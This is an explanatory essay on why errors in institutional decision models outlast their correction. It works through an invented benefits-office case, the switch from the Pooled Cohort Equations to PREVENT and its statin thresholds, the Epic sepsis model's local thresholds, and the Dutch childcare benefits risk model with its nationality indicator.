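# Why errors outlast the correction of an AI system

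## What a correction to a model changes and what it leaves in place

Government agencies, hospitals, courts and lenders use models to help decide what happens to people. A model is any procedure that turns facts about a case into a score or a recommendation. Some models come from machine learning, in which a computer works out the procedure from past cases; others are formulas written by an official. Both kinds can contain errors. By the time someone finds an error, the institution has usually built cut-offs, standard letters, case files, staffing plans and data-sharing agreements with other offices around the model's output. Correcting the model does not correct these, so the error can continue to harm people after the model is fixed.

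*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on predictive systems, which long concentrated on accuracy, should study the whole sequence from the prediction to the decision a person makes with it and the outcome that follows. The paper treats installing a predictive model as a change of policy, whether or not the organisation thinks of it that way. It also calls attempts at reform through the model alone "brittle", because front-line staff who disagree with the aim may ignore the output. Staff resistance is one of several reasons a correction to a model may not change outcomes.

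### One benefit claim, link by link

In an invented example, a benefits office pays a school cook 450 euros a month towards her rent. The office uses a model to estimate each claim's risk of overpayment from the tax authority's monthly wage records. The cook's employer files wages once a quarter, so the records show no pay for two months and then three months' wages in the third. In past claims, that pattern often accompanied undeclared work, so a model trained on those claims rates her as risky, although she has declared all her wages.

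Her score, the number or category a model gives to a case, is 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some months later an analyst notices the problem with quarterly filers, and the office retrains the model to handle them properly. The retraining changes only the model, which would now give the same claim a score of 35.

Correcting the model does not change the data. The database still shows two months without pay, and any other program that uses it, such as the one that calculates the cook's rent support, still reads zeros for those months. Correcting the records would have helped both programs.

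The update changes the scores of claims that arrive after it. The cook's score will change from 72 to 35 only if someone runs her old claim again, which won't happen if the office scores each claim just once, on arrival.

The threshold is the score at which an institution starts to treat a case differently. Here it is 60, which managers chose because it sent about 400 claims a week to the investigators, as many as they could handle. Half of those claims turned out to be correct. The retrained model is much better, putting only 250 claims a week above 60, of which 50 are correct. But retraining changes neither the threshold nor the number of investigators. Managers may accept some idle time, or they may lower the threshold until 400 claims a week come through again, in which case the office investigates as many people as before, on weaker grounds.

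A decision rule is the instruction for what happens to a case above or below the threshold. In this office, a score over 60 stops the payments and gives the claimant 21 days to send in payslips. If none arrive, the last six months of payments become a debt. The cook has moved house, so the letter goes to her old address, and she now owes 2,700 euros. With the better model and the old threshold, the number of people who wrongly face this rule falls from 200 a week to 50, but the rule is as harsh as before for those 50.

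The office also keeps the model's stored outputs, which may be scores, flags, debts or labels. The cook's file holds the 72, a "high risk" flag and the debt. Retraining the model doesn't delete any of these. Somebody has to find the affected files and cancel the entries separately, and that job may well belong to a different department.

Staff also continue to act on the error. The next caseworker to open the file sees the flag and asks for a year of bank statements instead of the usual three payslips. She cannot tell that the flag came from a fault her colleagues have since repaired.

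Other people may also have copies of the record. The housing department gets a monthly list of flagged claimants, a collection agency is handling the debt, and the analysts who will build next year's model have counted the cook's case as a confirmed overpayment. Correcting the model changes none of this unless someone tells these people about the error and they act on it.

How staff respond is the hardest link to predict, because they may not have followed the scores in the first place. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending job programmes for the unemployed. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so a more accurate version would presumably have changed little. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) describes a child-welfare service that introduced a risk tool more accurate than existing practice.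 Caseworkers overrode it more often than the evidence justified, and nobody had yet established why. Osoba and colleagues conclude that sound parts do not guarantee a sound system, which seems right, but they also note that such discretion is not necessarily bad. A caseworker who overrides a faulty score corrects the error before anyone has changed the model.

Better predictions sometimes lead to better outcomes for people. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which Liu and colleagues also cite, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The university tested an advising protocol that included the steps that follow the prediction.

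### Refused, partial and forward-only corrections

After someone discovers an error, it can persist in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the cook's neighbour, who has the same employer, applies for rent support a year after the analyst spotted the fault.

If the neighbour also scores 72, the correction was never made, because someone refused it or put it off. If she scores 35 but the payment program still reads two months of zero wages and miscalculates her rent support, the correction was partial, because the office repaired the model but didn't change the steps around it. If the neighbour's case is handled correctly but the cook still owes 2,700 euros, the correction was forward-only, meaning the new process works but decisions made under the old one remain in force.

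Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by spreading annual earnings evenly over fortnights, mainly shows refusal. The Royal Commission's report, excerpted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017 but instead committed to it further. Clinical risk scores mainly show partial correction, since a hospital can install a better score and keep the alert threshold it chose for the old one. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority reclaimed whole years of benefit from parents over small errors, mainly shows forward-only correction, because the debts and the damage outlasted both the risk model and the repayment rule.

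These labels describe the main difficulty in each situation, and one institution can go through all three in turn. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When the people in charge refuse a correction after seeing and rejecting the evidence of a model's faults, more evidence may achieve little. When a correction is partial, the rest of the workflow, the sequence of steps, people and computer systems through which a case passes, also needs work. When past decisions stand, even a perfect new process doesn't help the people who went through the old one, so the office has to find them.

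### Hand-written calculations

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Its core was a division sum with some rules around it, but officials and researchers tend to treat such systems together with AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions are older than AI and include systems that work out a payment from a formula. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening the "business rules and algorithms" behind automated decisions to independent experts. Liu and colleagues apply their framework to anything from a simple regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, to a large language model.

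The cook's case shows the reason for doing so. How the office arrived at 72 makes no difference from the decision rule onwards, and a debt on file is equally hard to remove whether it came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

Anyone with the right training can check a written rule against the law by reading it. Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services did this without outcome data in late 2014, before Robodebt began, and doubted that averaging income was consistent with legislation based on actual fortnightly income. Learned models can rarely be checked this way, and finding their errors usually means comparing many scores with what later happened to the people scored.

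An official who edits one line of a formula can generally work out which cases that line affects, but retraining a learned model can shift every score a little, including scores that were fine, so the office has to check its threshold again. A learned model can also pick up the old error again if its training data include the old decisions, whereas a formula stays the same until somebody rewrites it. A hand-written calculation may also have no separate score or threshold. Robodebt's calculation, for example, produced an amount owed without estimating how likely the debt was to be real.

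### Path dependence

An institution can change the other links as well, but this tends to get harder with time. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Some authors use the term for any influence of the past on the present. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, considers that too loose and reserves the term for processes in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave.

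The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea much of its formal shape. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, sets out one version, in which everyone faces the same payoffs:

| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
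|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person to choose takes A, because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That choice makes A slightly more attractive and leaves B at 4, so everyone after that takes A too. Each person makes the better choice given the payoffs at the time, but no one ever adopts B. Someone joining after ninety adoptions of B would have received 31, compared with 19 after ninety adoptions of A.

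Several mechanisms can produce this pattern. One is learning. People get better at whatever they do repeatedly, so an unfamiliar alternative looks worse by comparison. Caseworkers in the benefits office have a feel for what a 72 means and would have to develop a new one. Another mechanism is coordination. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once many more drivers use one side than the other, everyone joins them, whether or not it is the better side. Small rewards for switching then have no effect, because anyone who switched would be driving into oncoming traffic. The benefits office and the housing department that reads its flags are in a similar position, since neither can change the format alone.

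The third mechanism is investment, and the sources disagree about it. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, deny that money already spent creates path dependence by itself, because then every investment would create it. Puffert grants that durable equipment has some such effect but calls it the most trivial kind, which ends when the equipment wears out. Pierson, following Arthur, lists large set-up costs among the causes because they make it worthwhile to keep using the same thing. The benefits office has a reason to keep its software because replacing it would mean paying to rewrite every program that depends on it, not because of what it originally paid. The price of rewriting grows with each program the office connects.

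Railways show how these mechanisms combine. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches goes back to coal tramways near Newcastle, and Puffert points out that none of the early gauge-specific equipment is still in use. The gauge persists because railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A scale from 0 to 100 with a cut-off at 60 could last in much the same way. When the office orders a new model, it will probably ask for the same scale because the letters, the lists and the payment program all use it.

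The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such bad outcomes are common. They argued that if B is better, its supplier can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, and that if switching would cost more than it gains, not switching is efficient. Pierson accepts that the argument has merit for markets but thinks it applies poorly to politics, where competition is weak, time horizons are short and institutions are designed to resist change. A benefits office fits his description. It has no rival that could take over its claimants. It also pays for the switch, while the losses from the error fall on claimants, so not switching can look efficient to the office even when it is inefficient for everyone together.

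Not every stubborn error is path dependent. Unlike drivers on an island, managers can give orders, and Sydow and colleagues accept that an order may be enough to end a bad practice, though they think it often fails. On their account, anyone claiming path dependence should be able to identify a better alternative that the organisation cannot adopt and a self-reinforcing mechanism that prevents it from doing so. They also separate path dependence from escalating commitment, where people stick with a course that failed from the start because they would lose face by giving it up. Robodebt looks closer to escalating commitment, at least in early 2017, when ministers kept defending it even though its faults had become public within months of the full launch. The case is less clear-cut because the government had already written the savings into its budget, which made stopping expensive as well as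 embarrassing.

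## Thresholds that were set for the old score

The benefits office in the earlier example set its threshold at 60 because that kept its investigators busy. Thresholds in medicine usually have a different justification. A preventive drug helps some of the people who take it and burdens all of them, so doctors offer it only to people whose risk is high enough. Such a threshold refers to risk itself, so in principle it could stay the same when the model changes. Whether it should stay the same depends on how people chose the number.

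### Deriving a threshold from costs and benefits

Suppose a pill lowers the chance of a heart attack. Let p be a person's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years without the pill. Let B be the pill's average benefit to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack, and C the cost of taking it, including side effects, money and inconvenience. Everyone who takes the pill bears C, but only the people who were heading for a heart attack gain B. A doctor can't tell in advance who they are, so the expected benefit to any one person is p × B. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

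p × B > C, which is the same as p > C/B.

Suppose a heart attack takes away 1,600 days of healthy life and the pill prevents one heart attack in four, so B is 400 days. If taking the pill for ten years is as bad as losing 30 days, the threshold is 30/400, or 7.5%. Among 1,000 people with a 10% risk, 100 would have a heart attack without the pill, so treating everyone gains 40,000 days and loses 30,000. If their risk were 5%, treatment would gain only 20,000 days and still lose 30,000.

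The formula uses the true risk, but a clinic has only a score. A score is well calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 10 in every 100 people who score 10% go on to have the event. Suppose instead that the score is double the true risk, clinics treat everyone who scores 7.5% or more, and researchers then correct the model.

| True risk | Old score | Corrected score | Old score, threshold 7.5% | Corrected score, threshold 7.5% | Corrected score, threshold 3.75% |
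|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 3% | no pill | no pill | no pill |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | pill | no pill | pill |
| 9% | 18% | 9% | pill | pill | pill |

The patient in the middle row got the pill because her old score of 10% was above the 7.5% threshold. Her corrected score is 5%, so she would no longer qualify at that threshold. Clinics would have to halve the threshold to 3.75% to keep treating the same people. If they leave it at 7.5%, they will treat fewer people.

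If the committee worked out the 7.5% from costs and benefits, as above, the old score led clinics to treat people who were on average worse off for it, and the correction is meant to stop that. But the committee may instead have picked 7.5% because it approved of treating the patients whom the old score put above that line. If so, it was willing to treat people with a true risk of 3.75%, even if it didn't know that, and keeping 7.5% with the corrected score would withdraw the pill from people the committee meant to treat. Keeping the threshold is therefore also a choice about whom to treat, but it is easy to miss because nobody has to edit the guideline.

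### What the PREVENT equations would have changed

Something similar happened in the United States. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association began recommending the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years from factors such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. Their joint guidelines for doctors recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people with a risk of 7.5% or more. They recommended blood-pressure drugs for people with a risk of 10% or more whose blood pressure was only moderately high.

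The equations tended to overestimate risk. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* (Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues, 2018) puts the excess at 20% on average. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 40% to 80% for the present-day population.

In 2023 a group at the American Heart Association produced a replacement called PREVENT. The *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) explains that PREVENT draws on data from over 3 million recent patients, while the older equations drew on about 25,000 people, some born before 1930. PREVENT also takes kidney function into account, and it drops race as an input, as a 2021 formula for kidney function had done.

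PREVENT gives much lower risks than the old score. The American Heart Association nevertheless said in a statement that doctors could use it within the existing guidelines, which would have meant keeping the old thresholds. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of doing so in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*. They calculated both scores for 7,765 adults aged 30 to 79 from a federal health survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests, applied the unchanged thresholds and scaled the results up to the national population.

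Average risk among adults aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart attack, stroke or heart failure fell from 9.0% on the old equations to 4.6% on PREVENT. About 53% of this group moved to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. The number of adults taking a statin or recommended one fell by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Those who lost their recommendation had a median risk of 10.4% on the old equations and 5.3% on PREVENT, almost the same as the patient in the middle row of the table.

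The number of people who qualify for blood-pressure drugs fell much less, by 2.6 million from 75.3 million. Most qualify on their blood pressure alone, and the risk score matters only within a narrow band of readings. The harm from a miscalibrated score, or from a badly handled correction, depends partly on how many decisions the score determines.

In *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) ran a similar analysis on 3,785 people aged 40 to 75 from the same survey. They estimated that 17.3 million adults would lose a statin recommendation, including 4.1 million already taking the drug. Diao, Shi and colleagues got a lower figure partly because their main analysis counted everyone already on a statin as eligible under both scores. When they instead estimated what those people's cholesterol would have been without treatment, their figure rose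 to 19.4 million.

The proportional effect is largest among people not yet taking statins, whose doctors use the score to decide whether to start them. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, a study of 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt primary care clinics, found that switching equations cut eligibility by 78% among patients not taking statins.

Diao, Shi and colleagues also estimated the health effects. Only about 40% of people with a statin recommendation take one, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean about 5.8 million fewer people on the drug. Statins lower the risk of a heart attack or stroke by roughly a quarter, so there would be 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or 107,000 including the effect of fewer blood-pressure prescriptions. There would also be 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins sometimes cause.

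On these figures, a thousand people with a 5.3% risk who take statins for ten years have about 13 fewer heart attacks and strokes and 10 more cases of diabetes. If diabetes were the only downside and were as bad as a heart attack, the formula would give a threshold of 1% divided by 25%, or 4%. If it were half as bad, the threshold would be 2%. A threshold of 7.5% would require other downsides almost as large as the diabetes, even for someone who considers diabetes as bad as a heart attack. This rough calculation leaves out muscle complaints, money and the bother of a daily pill, but it suggests that people who agree on all the medical facts could still defend quite different thresholds.

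### The thresholds of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 blood-pressure guideline adopted a version of PREVENT, recalibrated the threshold to go with it, and left the other criteria mostly unchanged. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) compared eligibility under this guideline and its 2017 predecessor. Spitz and colleagues, from the same research group, describe the net change as minimal. Changing the threshold along with the score thus kept the number of eligible people about the same.

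The March 2026 cholesterol guideline also lowered its thresholds. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the new categories. The table lists them beside the old ones.

| Ten-year risk category | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT, 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | under 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% |
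| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

The guideline recommends a statin at 5% or higher, instead of the old 7.5%. Between 3% and 5%, it calls a statin reasonable after the doctor and patient discuss it.

Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* reproduces the committee's reasons. PREVENT estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than the old ones for the same patient, and about as many adults qualify for considering a statin at 3% on PREVENT as did at 5% on the old equations. In trials among people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms once ten-year risk reached about 3%. The committee therefore wanted both to keep a similar number of people eligible and to set the threshold where benefits exceed harms, and 3% happens to do both.

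The new thresholds match the old ones less closely at the higher level. If scores fall by 40% to 50%, the old 7.5% is equivalent to between 3.75% and 4.5%, so a threshold of 5% is stricter. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, measured the difference in survey data on 24,199 adults. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold removed 10.4 million people from the group taking statins or firmly recommended to take them. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

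That net figure combines losses and gains. Adults aged 40 to 75 lost 5.3 million recommendations. Most of the offsetting gain came from people aged 76 to 79, whom the old guideline had not assessed by risk score. Men lost 3.5 million recommendations, while women gained 0.6 million. The share of Black adults with a recommendation fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Diao, Buckley and colleagues think the difference probably reflects the removal of race from the equations, since the old ones gave Black adults a higher baseline risk.

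No single new threshold could have avoided this, because the old equations overestimated some people's risk by a larger proportion than others'. In the 2024 analysis, PREVENT scores were about 53% of the old ones for people in their forties and 39% for people in their seventies. If these ratios are taken at face value, the old 7.5% threshold corresponds to roughly 4.0% for the younger group and 2.9% for the older one. Even with the categories the committee designed for PREVENT, 22% of adults aged 40 to 75 without heart disease changed category.

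A shared threshold can also correspond to different true risks in different groups if the new score has errors of its own. In the validation data that Diao, Shi and colleagues discuss, observed risk rose 1.26 times as fast as the PREVENT score among Black adults and 1.06 times as fast among white adults. A score of 5% would then correspond to a true risk of about 6.3% for Black adults and 5.3% for white adults, so Black patients would need a somewhat higher true risk to qualify for the same drug.

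The 2026 guideline also added a route to statins that had little to do with correcting the old score. Adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% can qualify if their thirty-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, is between 160 and 189 milligrams per decilitre. With these weaker recommendations included, Diao, Buckley and colleagues found an increase of 20.8 million people instead of a decrease of 3.0 million.

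Other estimates of the whole guideline's effect vary. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million more eligible adults, and CP3's *Anderson's Statin Study Makes National Headlines* gives 21.5 million. Spitz and colleagues estimated only 11.2 million, but their sample represented 78 million adults, compared with 180 million for Diao, Buckley and colleagues. As a share of adults, Spitz and colleagues found the larger increase, 14.5 percentage points compared with 11.6.

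Spitz and colleagues also reversed the guideline's changes one at a time. Removing the thirty-year criterion cut the number of newly eligible people by 66%, while going back to the old equations cut it by only 11%. The new model on its own would have reduced prescriptions, but a new decision rule more than made up for the reduction. Anyone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the model had led to many more prescriptions.

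### Arguments over the lower thresholds

The case for keeping the 7.5% threshold is that it sets how much risk justifies a drug, and a better estimate of someone's risk doesn't change that. Diao, Shi and colleagues note that the rationale for the existing thresholds did not depend on which equation doctors used. On this view, the 14.3 million people were never at the level of risk at which the guideline was meant to recommend treatment. Treating people at low risk exposes them to side effects for little benefit, which is partly why some other organisations recommend more conservative thresholds.

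But statins are cheap and fairly safe, so C is small. Lowering LDL cholesterol reduces risk whatever the starting level. Khan and colleagues found that treating people with a ten-year risk between 3% and 5% lowers that risk by less than 2 percentage points (reported in HCPLive, 2025). They call this a more marginal benefit, but conclude that wider eligibility may still prevent the most disease because the drugs are safe and cost-effective.

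This second argument seems stronger as a case for a low threshold, but it would have applied just as well before PREVENT existed. If statins are worthwhile at a true risk of 3%, they were worthwhile at 3% in 2018 too. Many people at that risk were already getting statins because the old score overestimated their risk, so no one had to argue for treating them until the score was corrected. Diao made a related point when the 2024 study came out, warning in Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts more heart attacks and strokes* that updating risk estimates without reconsidering thresholds could change the recommended care of millions of people.

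Another objection is that the corrected score may be too low for deciding who should start a statin. The p in the formula is a person's risk *without* treatment, but many people in recent health records take statins, which lower their heart attack rates. A model that fits those rates well may therefore underestimate untreated risk. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both equations' estimates with what later happened to a large group of patients. The old equations overestimated risk in the group as a whole. Among patients who were not exposed to statins, however, they came close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, and PREVENT's estimates were too low.

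PREVENT includes statin use as an input, but people may start a statin after their risk has been calculated, which could explain part of the gap. If the finding holds elsewhere, some of what looked like error in the old score was appropriate for this decision, and lowering the threshold compensates for a weakness in the new score. A cost-benefit threshold set for one well-calibrated score cannot simply be reused for another if the two predict different things.

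The thirty-year criterion is open to question for a different reason. Diao, Buckley and colleagues say their survey has no thirty-year outcome data, so they could not check whether the thirty-year predictions are accurate. Yet most people aged 40 to 59 meet the 10% threshold. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that most newly eligible adults in a later study by Anderson's team had a ten-year risk below 3%. Their gain depends on decades of treatment, so the ten-year calculations above are of little use in estimating it.

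Anderson and colleagues would prefer to rely less on exact cut-offs. According to U.S. Medicine's *VA Researchers Helped Lead Study on Overestimation of ASCVD Risk*, they consider risk estimation uncertain and unstable enough that guidelines should emphasise explaining the risk and deciding with the patient. This would reduce the effect of a model update, since a patient whose score fell from 8% to 5% would have a slightly different conversation instead of losing a recommendation. This is harder where software has to decide every few minutes whether to interrupt someone.

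### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. A hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model.

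The best-known independent test came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays with an alert threshold of 6. The model flagged 18% of the patients, and 12% of those had sepsis. It caught only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to test the model in other hospitals, and tests it in two emergency departments in Houston.

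A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms, and it could not have made the model better at distinguishing patients who had the condition from those who didn't. One fault was that the model's inputs included whether a patient was receiving antibiotics. A score that rises after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics comes too late to be much use, because the doctor already suspects an infection.

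In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a different type of model and could be tuned on data from a hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The software calculated both versions' scores for every patient, but only the new version triggered alerts.

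The new version did better at every health system. The researchers measured how often each version ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92.

To compare the four systems on equal terms, Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for the threshold in each system at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of patients flagged, shown in the table below, is calculated from their other figures.

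| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | about 19% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | about 15% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | about 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | about 5% | 20% |

To catch 60% of cases, the same vendor's model for the same condition needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Michigan's threshold would have given Emory's staff more alerts than they needed to reach the 60% target. That target is only a benchmark for the comparison, and a hospital might reasonably aim higher or lower.

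*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains part of the reason. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. A hospital therefore can't calculate C/B and enter it as the threshold. It first has to find out from its own patients how often sepsis follows each score. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. With the locally tuned models in the table, a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

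Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from large university hospitals, where sepsis more often begins late in a complicated stay and is harder to predict. The other two systems had more patients who arrived with sepsis already developing, and the model did better there. Even with perfect software support, a large referral hospital would probably have to accept more false alarms than a community hospital to catch the same share of cases.

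In the Michigan figures, the old version flagged 18% of patients in 2021 and caught a third of the sepsis cases. The new version, at a threshold of 14, flags about 19% and catches 60%. That is a considerable improvement, although the comparison is rough because the two studies counted patients differently. But in both studies about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so nurses may have found the alerts no more trustworthy than before and might not change their habits much.

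The newer results may make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

When the four systems switched versions, they tuned the model on their own records. Any hospital that does the same has to choose a new threshold for the tuned scores and decide how often the software may repeat an alert for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the total number of alerts but left the proportion of false alarms high. The four systems changed the model that triggered the alerts but kept the rest of their clinical workflow the same.

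Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The number of patients affected depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. At Emory about 10% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria before the model produced a usable score, and at Michigan 30% did. A faster blood test might have helped those patients, but a lower alert threshold would not have.

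## Risk scores and the all-or-nothing rule in Dutch childcare benefits

A false sepsis alert takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a high score from the model that Dutch officials used for childcare benefits could lead to a demand that parents repay a whole year's benefits. This was mostly because of what the officials did after the model selected a case.

Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for registered childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households receive it. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax authority, pays it in advance. It bases the payments on the income and hours of care that parents expect, and settles the final amount later. About a third of the recipients of its benefits have to return some or all of the money. During the 2010s Toeslagen wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed sums that many of them could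 not pay. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

### How the model scored applications

The fullest description of the "risk classification model" is in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the finance ministry's letter to parliament of 26 November 2021. Staff at Toeslagen built the model in 2013 for childcare benefit and rent benefit. They started with applications that colleagues had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect, and listed indicators that might help to tell the two apart. For childcare benefit, these included the applicant's income, age and existing benefit debts, whether they had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home.

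The model learned cut-offs and weights for the indicators. For instance, if errors were more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, it would use 10 kilometres as a cut-off and raise the score of any application with a longer distance. It gave more weight to indicators that separated the incorrect examples from the correct ones more sharply.

Nobody established why the indicators correlated with errors. One indicator for rent benefit was a rent divisible by ten, probably because a round number suggests that the applicant did not copy it from the lease. According to the ministry's later analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), 42% of the rent benefit applications sent for review had such a rent, compared with 6% of all applications.

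Analysts regularly retrained the model on newly checked applications, so the weights could change from month to month. Each month, before payments went out, Toeslagen ran the model on every draft decision and gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Toeslagen staff then manually reviewed as many of the highest-scoring new applications and changes as they had time for. The data protection authority heard two versions of the threshold, according to its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). In one, reviewers got the 100 highest-scoring cases, and in the other they got every case above 0.8 plus the next highest. The number must have varied, since Toeslagen did about 26,000 of these childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 360 a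 month. An applicant's chance of a review depended on how everyone else scored that month and on how many reviewers were free.

The reviewers saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. A high score could not prejudice them, but they also couldn't tell when a score was based on a poor indicator.

### The nationality indicator

One indicator was "Dutch citizen yes/no". Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and a "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The Ministerie van Financiën gives two reasons for including it. In 2013 the country was preoccupied with a fraud in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The model used the same kind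 of score for organised crime and for people who needed help.

As the model processed more correct applications from non-Dutch parents, the indicator lost its predictive value. Analysts removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that Toeslagen's use of the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory, because less intrusive methods were available and nothing justified the difference in treatment.

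Removing the nationality indicator seems to have made little difference to who got high scores. Officials looked at the 1,000 highest scores from the childcare model in one month of 2019, when it no longer used nationality. About 21% of those applicants were not Dutch, compared with 4.5% of the other applicants. The share was also 21% among all the childcare applicants whom Toeslagen reviewed after a high score between 2015 and 2019.

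Other indicators presumably had much the same effect. One was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Toeslagen described in its documentation as a way to tell how long someone had been in the Netherlands. These numbers had a median age of 2 years in the group selected for childcare reviews and 28 years among all recipients.

Toeslagen stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. Its managers formally retired the model in July 2020 because nobody had properly documented the privacy risks, as European data protection law requires. Neither decision was based on a finding that the scores were inaccurate.

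### From a high score to a stopped benefit

A new applicant selected for review got no money until the review was over, which could take one to several months. A selected applicant who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

Reviewers usually wrote to the parent asking for documents, such as proof of working hours or of payments to the childcare provider. Some asked for a few documents and others for complete records over a long period. Many parents did not answer or sent only part of what the reviewer had requested.

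The best evidence on this stage comes from the department itself, now called Dienst Toeslagen. For its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 old files, half of them selected by the model. In the childcare files from the model, 448 parents had received a request for proof, and 221 of them had not replied in full. Only 71 of the 221 got a reminder, although the law required Toeslagen to send one and set a new deadline before stopping the benefit. In some procedures, staff had stopped the benefit on the same day they sent the reminder.

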